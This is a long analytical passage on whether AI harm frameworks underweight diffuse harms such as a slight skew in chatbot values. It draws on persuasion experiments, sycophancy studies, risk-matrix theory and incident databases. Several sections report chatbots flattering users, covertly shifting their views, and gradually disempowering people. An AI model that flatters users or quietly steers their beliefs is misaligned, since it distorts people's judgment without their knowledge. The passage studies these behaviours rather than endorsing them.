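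Britain offers better support for the distraction claim. At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks covered topics related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to bias and misinformation. This division of work is sensible if somebody checks that those processes are dealing with these problems. A House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

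When the government removed bias from the AI Security Institute's focus in 2025, it put more emphasis on national security and on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. These crimes are present harms too, so fear of extinction can't be the whole reason the government dropped bias. A government that wanted to look tough on crime might have made the same change even if nobody had warned about superintelligence.

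### How far each claim holds

Reading about extinction risk from AI probably doesn't make ordinary readers less concerned about present harms in the short run. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in large experiments, and the one result that suggested distraction didn't hold up. Years of coverage could still affect readers in ways that five headlines don't.

There is no good evidence that ethics organizations have lost grants because donors became afraid of extinction, though their share of total funding may well have fallen. Concern about extinction could more plausibly have displaced work on present harms inside AI companies, where the two share staff and budgets, but commercial motives explain the decline of bias research at least as well. Nobody has the data to say whether this concern also draws students and researchers away from careers working on present harms.

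The claim about policy is wrong as a general rule, because Washington in 2023 and California in 2025 acted on both kinds of harm. It is partly right about the British summit, which gave existential risk most of the agenda. The conflict over openly published models is real wherever lawmakers take up the issue.

Less talk of extinction would probably do little to help a study of a chatbot's political lean. Humanity AI's open call has no obvious place for such a study, and companies that have lost interest in publishing on bias would not regain it just because their executives stopped worrying about AI takeover.

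## How much harm could a slight skew in AI values do?

Studying a chatbot's political lean is worth the money only if such leans do real harm. Nobody has measured the total harm, but a made-up example shows how it could be large. Suppose a billion people each make one decision a week based on an AI system's advice, and a skew in the system makes one in a thousand of those decisions $20 worse. These users make 52 billion such decisions a year. The skew worsens 52 million of them, costing the users $1.04 billion in total.

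That is slightly more than California's billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe, but it averages about a dollar per user. There is also no event to report, and someone who loses $20 will probably blame bad luck. The total depends entirely on the guesses. If the skew worsens one decision in 100,000 instead, the loss falls to $10.4 million, which is small for a product with a billion users.

### Why a shared skew adds up

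People got bad advice from friends, newspapers and salesmen long before chatbots. Much of it did little to change overall outcomes, such as election results, because the errors pointed in different directions.

Suppose a million people ask for advice on how to vote, and each answer shifts its reader one point to the left or right at random. The shifts mostly cancel, leaving a typical net shift of about 1,000 points (the square root of a million). If every answer also shifts its reader a hundredth of a point to the left, that lean adds up to 10,000 points. The lean is a hundredth the size of the random shifts but has ten times their effect on the total. The gap widens with more people, because the lean's effect grows in proportion to their number, while the random shifts' effect grows only with its square root.

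Errors that are even slightly related also fail to cancel. If N errors have a typical size s and a correlation ρ with each other, then:

typical error of the average = s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

When the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average of a million of them is typically off by a thousandth of s. When ρ is just 0.01, the average is typically off by at least a tenth of s, however many people there are. The average can therefore be much further off when people get their advice from one source, or from several that make the same mistakes, than when their sources err independently.

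Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a total and still harm individuals. If a chatbot tells half its users to save too much and the other half to save too little, average savings may be about right even though every user is worse off. Random errors would therefore cost people money in the $20 example too. A shared skew is more dangerous than random errors mainly where many decisions feed into one result, such as an election or a market price.

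### Do harms too small to notice count?

Derek Parfit used a story about "harmless torturers" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to test the objection that a harm nobody notices isn't a harm, even when it is repeated a billion times. At first, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a dial a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference that any one turn makes, but ends up in severe pain. Then each torturer instead turns the dial once for every victim. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but each torturer can now say that no victim noticed what he did.

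Parfit thought the torturers still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people. Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), doubted that such cases are possible. The victim's last report differs from the first, so at least one turn must make a noticeable difference, and each torturer risks being the one who makes it. The excuse fails on either account, but the $20 example is closer to Kagan's, since 999 decisions come out the same and one comes out noticeably worse.

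But the torturers' victims each end up in agony, while the chatbot's users each lose very little. Parfit's story shows that tiny harms can add up to a grave harm to one person, but not that small harms to many people can be as bad as a grave harm to one.

T. M. Scanlon denied that small losses to many people can add up to outweigh a grave harm to one person. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagined a man, Jones, trapped in a television station's transmitter room and receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint anywhere near as strong as his. On this view, 52 million losses of $20 can't outweigh one death.

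Alastair Norcross replied to this kind of view in *Comparing Harms* (1997) by pointing out that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet most of us accept a higher one because it is convenient. Someone who agrees with Scanlon can answer that drivers accept a small risk in return for a benefit to themselves, which is very different from leaving Jones in agony. That is a good answer, but AI funders, like the people who set speed limits, usually choose between risks to people nobody can identify yet.

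A funder who refuses to add up small losses still can't ignore the skew, because a small average loss can include grave harms to a few people. If one in a million of the 52 million worsened decisions led to a death, perhaps because a user put off seeing a doctor, 52 people would die each year. Scanlon's argument is no reason to discount those deaths.

### How far AI shifts opinions, and for how long

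Experiments show that a biased AI system can change people's opinions without their noticing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favored one side, and it influenced both what they wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

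*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by some of the same researchers, with 2,582 people in total. In one, people wrote about standardized testing while an AI assistant offered to finish their sentences with arguments in favor of it. Their views moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote without help. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. In the other experiment, which covered subjects such as the death penalty and fracking, warning some people that the assistant was biased made no difference.

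Half a point is a lot, but the researchers measured it right after people wrote an essay on the subject. Other experiments also measured effects later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) recontacted some British adults a month after they discussed politics with models that tried to change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people after five to ten months. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared people's moral judgments after conversations with a persuasive chatbot and a neutral one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, included a smaller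 test in which a chatbot praised social media.

| Experiment | Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brief chatbot interactions* | Moral judgments | Two weeks | About 120% |
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | Three weeks | 60% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | British politics | One month | 36% to 42% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans* | Attitudes | Five to ten months | 15% |

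The exception is the effect on moral judgments, which appeared to grow. But that experiment analyzed only about 50 people, and the later result is barely statistically significant, so the growth may well be chance. In the larger experiments, the effects faded substantially but didn't disappear.

Fading matters less if people keep using the chatbot. Suppose each month of use shifts a person's views by the same amount, and each shift fades at a steady rate that leaves 15% of it after ten months. The person's views would keep moving for a while, then settle at a total shift of a little under six times the effect of one month. So a chatbot with a permanent lean could keep people's views shifted for as long as they used it, even though the effect of each month fades.

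The main experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closest to testing this. They built a chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's own view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

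The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect of the quiet persuasion was building up.

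The chatbot mostly lacked opportunities to influence people. After five weeks, only a third of the group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Even then, 40% never had such a conversation. If those conversations were the only way the chatbot could influence people, its effect on the people who had them was still small, at about 0.057 standard deviations.

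This is the best evidence that a slight skew does little harm, especially since the researchers tried hard to give the chatbot openings, which nobody would do for an accidental skew. But a chatbot that cares a little more about freedom than equality can show it without anyone mentioning a particular policy, in answers about rent, schools or a quarrel at work. Velez and colleagues also pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions, whereas a skew pushes everybody the same way. And if 100 million people vote, even 1 percentage point is a million votes, enough to decide a close election.

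Opinions may also be a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between how much AI conversations changed attitudes and how much they changed behavior. In one of its studies, giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to change what they did. Surveys of opinion could therefore overstate or understate the harm.

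### Flattery

Sycophancy skews a chatbot toward its user. It pushes people on the left and right in opposite directions, so its effects on an election might partly cancel out, but its effects on people's private lives don't.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

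In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or a critical one. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends than those who talked to the critical one. They were also more inclined to use the model again. The experiment had no neutral model, so some of the difference may come from the criticism rather than the flattery.

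*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral model for comparison in its main experiment, which ran for three weeks with 1,364 people. Those who talked to the flattering model rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The people who used the flattering model didn't spend less time with others or become less humble about their own opinions. The difference in satisfaction is small, but three weeks is a short time in a friendship.

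In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging models. About 55% chose to continue with the flattering model, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

### Harm in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They used Claude to rate the conversations so that nobody had to read users' private messages.

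The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. For example, Claude sometimes confirmed users' suspicions that family members or intelligence agencies were plotting against them. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind. In 0.048% of conversations there were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had written, which they later regretted. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, but they could detect one only if the user recognized it and said so in the same conversation.

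These harms are rare and serious. On the study's scale, an AI system that subtly influences the values of a user who remains in charge counts as "mild", and the headline figures exclude mild cases. Reading each conversation separately would also tend to miss a slight lean, which may show only when somebody compares thousands of answers. So we can't use the study to estimate how much harm a diffuse skew does. It does show that an average can hide a few people who suffer badly, and that users' ratings won't reveal the problem, since users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to conversations in general.

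### Three routes to very large harm

None of this evidence shows harm close to a catastrophe. There are three main arguments for how small harms from AI could become catastrophic, and each depends on something beyond the skew itself.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that smaller harms could accumulate until society can no longer absorb a shock. One disturbance spreads to connected systems, the damage in each makes the others worse, and eventually a modest trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 with several problems that might each be manageable alone: fabricated evidence has ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

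Climate change works in a similar way, with individually trivial emissions adding up to a significant total. A value skew could contribute to cumulative harm by making public debate a little worse, so that people respond badly to the next crisis. This argument assumes that damage builds up faster than societies repair it and spreads between systems. If courts, newspapers and elections recover between shocks, the harms remain separate.

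*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different process, which doesn't require a collapse. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge lose to those that don't. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. The companies can then use their wealth to influence the laws that might have restrained them. People could permanently lose control of their future, even if each AI system does what its owner wants.

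People could lose power to AI even if its values weren't skewed, but a slight skew could speed up the process or influence where it leads. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people working alone before AI replaces anybody. If the assistants' values influence the teams' work, more and more of what society produces will reflect those values. This loss of power depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in nearly every important role, and on people being unable to agree to keep those roles for themselves. A chatbot that influences voters who still hold power is a much smaller problem.

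Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both accounts for including feedback that makes things worse but not feedback that makes them better. People who see their jobs and influence disappearing will probably organize, vote and strike, and some of them will succeed. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by arguing that economic pressure would weaken political resistance, but Jedlička is right that such pressure needn't always overcome resistance. The criticism is weaker for a slight skew, because people organize against problems they notice, and a slight skew may go unnoticed. Resistance could also do harm. Jedlička thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

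The third argument concerns futures that go well by ordinary standards. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) essay series from the research organization Forethought, argues that even a rich and peaceful civilization could miss most of the value it might have achieved. This could happen if the value of the future is a product of many factors, each between 0 and 1, as the forum post *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* suggests. The factors might include how well society treats animals or digital minds. If ten factors each reach 0.9, the future has only 35% of its possible value (0.9¹⁰). If nine are 1 and the other is 0.1, it has 10%.

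A slight error in one factor still reduces the total value only slightly, by 1% if that factor is 0.99 and the rest are perfect. For a slight skew to forfeit most of the future's value, it would have to affect many factors at once (a hundred factors at 0.99, multiplied together, leave about 37%) or lead to a very different choice on one of them.

The same post gives an example from population ethics. Some people think the best future would contain as many good lives as possible, even if each were somewhat less happy. By that standard, a small population of extremely happy people would miss almost all possible value. On some other views, choosing the large population could be the mistake. A faint preference for either side in AI systems could therefore matter a great deal if those systems advised the people who decide how to settle space.

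This argument needs two premises. The first is that the best futures are a narrow target, and the second is that the skew lasts until the important choices are made and nobody reverses those choices. The first is hard to accept. On a scale from extinction at 0 to the best achievable future at 1, a narrow target implies that many futures that would seem wonderful to us, even if guaranteed, are worse than a 60% chance of the best future with a 40% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge this in *No Easy Eutopia* but still conclude that the target is probably narrow. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* adds that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value needn't be bleak, since our own world with all its pain removed might score no higher. Multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 also leaves out futures worse than extinction,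 which a moral mistake could presumably produce too.

### Reasons to expect modest harm

Competition might keep the harm small. If different companies' chatbots lean in different directions, their effects on an election partly cancel, and users who compare them may notice the differences. Neither happens if the chatbots all lean the same way, which is plausible because companies train them on much of the same text.

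The evidence that AI models resemble one another is disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that nearly all the answers fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reanalyzed the answers and found one dominant comparison and a long list of rarer ones. It also found that the similarity test was too easy to pass, because between 20% and 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas still counted as alike. Changing the instructions alone made the answers more varied. Neither paper settles whether competing chatbots share political or moral values, because models that use the same metaphor can still give different answers about taxes.

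Users also resist a biased AI to some extent. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025), people judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI system's answer. When it disagreed with them, they kept their own answer about two thirds of the time. They changed it the other third, which is a lot when the AI's errors all go in the same direction.

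People resist influence best when it is obvious. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company that pushed its views that openly would risk losing customers. A slight skew carries less risk, and the people in the writing experiments mostly thought their biased assistant was reasonable and balanced.

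Retraining is probably the strongest reason for optimism. A company can correct a chatbot for all its users at once, whereas a prejudice that has spread through a population may take generations to fade. In the example at the start of this section, fixing the skew after six months would cut the first year's loss from $1.04 billion to $520 million and prevent any loss after that. The effect on users' opinions would probably fade too. A new model might inherit the same skew from the same training data, but researchers who had found it once would know what to test for.

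Correcting a skew depends on somebody finding it and persuading the AI company that it is a mistake. Journalists, rival companies and researchers can do that fairly easily when a chatbot gets facts wrong or treats one party's voters worse than another's. It is much harder when the skew concerns a question like how many people should exist, because there is no agreed answer to compare the chatbot's answers with.

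## Do the frameworks give diffuse harms too little weight?

Harm-triage frameworks give diffuse harms too little weight if moving some money or effort to them, away from the problems that get it now, would do more good. Low spending on diffuse harms isn't enough to show this. A skew in AI values, for example, could do enormous harm in total and still deserve its low place on funders' lists if nobody knows how to reduce it or the money would do more good elsewhere.

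Suppose a research group asks for $2 million to look for skews in popular chatbots, and has a 10% chance of ending one six months early. If the skew makes one in a thousand weekly decisions $20 worse for a billion users, as in the earlier example, six months of it costs them $520 million, so the project is worth $52 million in expectation. A funder would need a good reason to reject it, such as an even better use for the $2 million. If the skew worsens only one decision in 100,000, the project is worth $520,000, which is less than it costs. The funder should then reject it, and doing so would not give the diffuse harm too little weight.

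Nobody has good enough numbers to settle the matter this way. It is easier to check whether the methods for ranking harms consistently underrate diffuse ones. This could happen because thresholds apply to single events, measurable risks attract tests and budgets, harm without a clear cause or victim goes unrecorded, or people respond weakly to large numbers.

### Adding up small harms

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example from the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, which adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. Another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard that sorts hazards by frequency and severity, both faults would arguably get the top rating for frequency. But a one-ounce spill counts as negligible under the standard, so the first fault comes out as a medium risk and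 the second as a high risk, even though the first spills more than five times as much fuel.

The ranking goes wrong because the severity rating describes a single spill and the top frequency rating has no upper limit, so spills that happen once a week get the same frequency rating as spills that happen 840 times a week. Small harms from a chatbot with a billion users are an extreme case of the same problem. California's threshold also gives frequent small harms too little weight, because it applies to a single incident. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates reported incidents from negligible to catastrophic, and its makers warn that this scale misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs.

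Some definitions exclude the combined harm of several events. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for one decisive event, no matter how bad several smaller events might be together.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) instead asked 272 experts to rate the total harm they expected from each of 24 AI risks over five years, so they could add up small harms. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds and could change their ratings after seeing each other's reasons. On the survey's scale, a financial loss between $100 million and $10 billion is severe. The skew in the $20 example would cost $5.2 billion over five years, so it would count as severe even though each separate loss is trivial.

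False or misleading information, which often does harm through many small errors, ranked fifth in severity. It scored 3.44 out of 5, just below weapons and cyberattacks at 3.49.

An incident threshold is still a sensible trigger for an emergency report, since a company can't report a gradual harm within 72 hours of when it happens. But it leads to errors when people also use it to decide which harms are worth studying.

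### Cox's proof about risk matrices

Many organizations sort risks with a matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other, and a color or rating in each cell. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one in such a grid.

Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the main step. If risk is likelihood multiplied by severity, all the points with the same risk lie on a curve that slopes downward, because a more severe harm must be less likely to carry the same risk. The borders between cells, however, are all horizontal or vertical. A curve that passes through the middle of a border between a low-rated cell and a high-rated one therefore has some points in the low-rated cell above it and some points in the high-rated cell below it.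 The points above the curve carry more risk than those below it, but the matrix gives them the lower rating.

A two-by-two grid is enough to show this. Suppose anything above 0.5 counts as high. A fault gets a high rating if it is high on both measures, a medium rating if it is high on only one, and a low rating if it is high on neither.

| Fault | Likelihood | Severity | Matrix rating | Likelihood × severity |
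|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.14 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.035 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

Fault A has the lowest rating but is four times as large a risk as either of the others. Likelihood and severity add up to 0.75 for all three faults, and whenever they do, every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low. A manager who chose between them at random would do better than one who followed the ratings, which is why Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for some sets of risks.

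However, fault C is frequent and mild, like a diffuse harm, and the matrix rates it too high. Cox's proof shows that matrices misrate some risks, but not that they always underrate diffuse harms. Whether they do depends on what the severity scale measures. Under Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix, everything in the lowest severity column must get the lowest rating, however likely it is. This is reasonable if severity means total damage. If it means the damage in one case, a $20 loss that happens 52 million times a year gets the lowest rating.

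Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested how much this matters in practice with Canadian data on infections from blood transfusions. The worst infections tended to be the rarest, which is the pattern that causes trouble for matrices in Cox's proof. The matrix put the real infections in the right order, although its low category contained risks that differed a thousandfold. It made the errors Cox predicted only after they added hypothetical infections that fitted the same pattern.

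The matrix also rated Epstein–Barr virus, which was common but fairly mild, above rarer and more serious infections such as hepatitis B. This was possible because the frequency scale ran from about one in a million to near certainty. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that people should use matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them. Assessing a diffuse harm requires adding up many small risks, but they cite an international standard's warning that users can't add up several low risks in a matrix to make a medium one.

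### Harms that are easy to measure

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides AI harms into tangible and intangible ones. Other people can see and verify a tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, but they usually can't observe an intangible harm directly. For example, if a child watches a violent video, a bystander can see the video and the child's tears, but not the psychological harm.

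Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible from intangible harm because people agree more readily about tangible harm, which makes the data cleaner. They don't argue that tangible harm is worse. But a company that relies on the cleaner data will learn far more about physical injuries than about lost trust, and will find it easier to write tests for injuries.

Saeri and colleagues found a possible sign of this bias. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when experts chose the three risks that worried them most, but 20th when experts rated severity. The severity scale may miss part of what worries people about overreliance, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on financial harm because it is easy to quantify. But all the experts chose their top worries, while only experts in a given risk rated its severity, so experts in other risks may have worried too much about overreliance.

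OpenAI tracks only risks it can measure. Engineers who use failure mode and effects analysis, a method for finding faults in products, do nearly the reverse and give a fault higher priority if it is hard to detect. Krisper is right to object that a hazard doesn't become less severe because somebody can detect it, but a company deciding where to look for unknown faults has good reason to give extra attention to those its usual tests would miss.

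Some preference for measurable harms is justified, since a funder can't learn much from a project if nobody can tell whether it worked. This is a reason to wait for a good measure before funding work to correct a harm, but not a reason to withhold money for developing the measure. Companies can already test a chatbot's political lean fairly well, for example, but they lack a measure of how that lean affects people.

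### Harm that nobody records

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out what its editors accept. An incident must be a specific event or a traceable series of events, with an identifiable AI system, actual harm or a near miss, and adequate evidence. The editors also use a "but-for" test to judge whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

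Even minor harms, such as a corrected court filing or brief damage to someone's reputation, can qualify as incidents. But editors normally exclude claims about totals that nobody can trace to particular events, and they file studies that report only a pattern as "issues" rather than incidents.

The database could therefore include a job applicant rejected by biased software, if a report documented the case, but not the chatbot's slight political lean, because there is no event to describe. A deliberate propaganda campaign can count as one incident, since it has organizers, targets and a beginning. So if a planned campaign and an unplanned lean changed people's opinions equally, editors would probably record only the campaign.

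The but-for test can also exclude harms that are measurable only across a whole population. Suppose 10,000 of a chatbot's users would have died of certain illnesses in a year anyway, and a skew in its medical advice leads to 52 more deaths from the same illnesses. Researchers might establish the number of extra deaths by comparing users with similar people who didn't use the chatbot, but they couldn't say which 52 of the 10,052 deaths it caused, so each family's case would fail the test. CSET's framework similarly requires a clear chain of events from the AI's behavior to the harm.

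These rules have the benefit of making the records easy to check. Atherton and McGregor also call the exclusions presumptions, which editors may depart from. The October 2026 edition of the guide added "epistemic integrity" and "information integrity" to its terms for what AI can harm. Other fields use different methods to count diffuse harm. Epidemiologists, for example, estimate deaths from air pollution by comparing populations rather than by counting death certificates that mention it.

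People underestimate diffuse harms when they treat incident records as a complete count of harm. MIT's tracker, for instance, rates only incidents in the AI Incident Database. MIT warns that the reports are voluntary and are a biased sample, but a reader who looks only at the totals could still conclude that diffuse harm hardly exists.

### Why a bigger number may not help

In an experiment from the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group heard that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People would pay only a tenth more to save a hundred times as many birds, a pattern psychologists call scope neglect.

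The case for acting on a diffuse harm depends almost entirely on how many people it affects. If people picture one user losing $20 and barely adjust for the other 52 million losses, they will rank the harm far too low.

The problem is somewhat smaller than the experiment suggests. The questionnaire also described the birds as a share of their population, from far below 1% to about 2%, so people may have thought of all three amounts as small. Other surveys have found that people will pay more to prevent larger harms, though often not in proportion. Funders who multiply numbers on paper are also somewhat protected against the bias.

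Scope neglect doesn't specifically favor extinction over diffuse harm either, because people also struggle to feel the difference between a million deaths and eight billion. Parfit compared two nuclear wars to try to make people notice that difference. But a takeover is more vivid than a slight skew, even to somebody who ignores the numbers.

### What lists of AI risks mention

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is a database of AI risks that researchers at MIT and elsewhere compiled from other people's lists. The 2025 edition sorts 1,612 risks from 65 documents into seven areas.

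| Risk area | Share of risks | Share of documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 75% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 19% | 76% |
| Malicious use | 16% | 71% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 15% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 68% |
| Human–computer interaction | 7% | 49% |
| Misinformation | 4% | 46% |

The lists don't neglect diffuse harms as a group, although the two areas at the bottom cover much of the diffuse influence that chatbots may have on their users. Socioeconomic and environmental harm, which includes inequality and the concentration of power, appears in more documents than any other area, and much of it builds up gradually. Unfair discrimination alone appears in 63% of the documents, compared with 48% for AI that pursues its own goals.

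These figures show how often frameworks mention a risk, not how much effort goes into addressing it. Splitting toxic content into ten types adds ten risks to the database even if nobody spends money on them, and a funder can spend $160 million on a problem that has only one entry. A newer edition, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation, although it is larger, with 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

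The figures are more useful for finding gaps. Neil Thompson, one of the database's creators, said the team planned to look for cases where everyone focuses on one risk and overlooks others "of similar importance", according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. The loss of a shared sense of reality may be such a case. Only 16% of the documents mention it, but 21.6% of the experts in the 2026 survey put it among their top three worries, the same share as for dangerous AI capabilities. The chatbot's slight lean doesn't have its own place among the database's 24 subcategories and falls somewhere between discrimination and misinformation.

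### Evidence against the charge

Safety researchers do study gradual harm. Among the safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified as concerning a lack of monitoring, accumulative systemic risk was one of the most common subjects, alongside the difficulty of interpreting AI systems. One of the two sorted the papers from titles and abstracts, and Kasirzadeh developed the idea of accumulative AI risk, so they may have been especially likely to notice it. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that the safety community considers only sudden disasters. Safety papers have also become more similar to ethics papers over time, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI writing tools may have made all the papers sound more alike.

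Ethics researchers also cover several diffuse harms, including systems that encode human values incorrectly and the erosion of civic debate. Some companies have put manipulation back into their frameworks, mostly under legal pressure.

Companies have also acted quickly on at least one diffuse harm. After users complained about GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew the update responsible within days. It later said it would treat behavioral problems in a model as reasons to block a launch. No law required this, and OpenAI's framework for severe harm didn't cover sycophancy. But users had noticed the flattery and mocked it in public, so the episode is weaker evidence of how companies would respond to a skew that people don't notice.

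The 2026 survey gives the most direct evidence that experts take slow-building harms seriously. The experts judged that five risks would each still have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical steps against them. Three of the five were inequality and unemployment, environmental harm, and the concentration of power. The exact percentages deserve little trust, because experts rated risks in their own fields and Saeri and colleagues present the figures as beliefs rather than forecasts with a track record. But those three risks would be unlikely to rank so high if experts had a strong general bias against gradual harms.

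### Reasons to keep diffuse harms low on the list

The best defense of the current priorities is that most diffuse harms are reversible, so a funder who can't pay for everything should prevent the harms nobody can undo and fix the rest later. This is a strong argument for postponing the correction of a skew that a company can remove by retraining.

This is a weaker argument for postponing the search for the skew, because the harm continues until somebody finds it. Researchers also can't go back and record what people believed before they started using a chatbot. If nobody collects that information now, it may be impossible to tell later how much the chatbot changed their beliefs.

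Another defense is that diffuse harms are hard to reduce. Saeri and colleagues' results give this little support. Experts estimated that practical steps would cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, a 44% reduction, and the chance of one from concentrated power from 18% to 11%, a 39% reduction. The first risk fell by more percentage points mostly because it started higher. The experts also had no budget to work with, so their estimates don't show how much a given amount of spending would reduce either risk.

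A slight skew in a chatbot's answers may be easier to reduce than inequality, since retraining changes the answers for every user at once. But more money won't necessarily produce agreement about how a neutral chatbot would answer.

The remaining defense is that somebody else is dealing with the problem. This is often true, so a safety funder needn't pay for every study of biased hiring software. But the defense holds only if somebody can name who is doing the work. For most risks, the experts in the 2026 survey gave the main responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Yet OpenAI said that many problems with persuasion need solutions across society, and the British government said that others were addressing bias. If the parties with the most responsibility each expect someone else to act, the problem may go unaddressed.

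These defenses are strongest against a large program to correct slight skews, which would be expensive and would start before anybody knew how much harm the skews do. They are much weaker against a modest effort to find skews and measure their effects. That work is cheap by the field's standards, and without it nobody can check whether the harm is small, reversible or someone else's responsibility.

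### Possible remedies and their costs

A company could keep its threshold for single incidents and also estimate the yearly total for each type of harm across all cases. Krisper recommends replacing rating scales with quantities, given as ranges to show their uncertainty. CSET planned to add measures of severity and spread to its framework.

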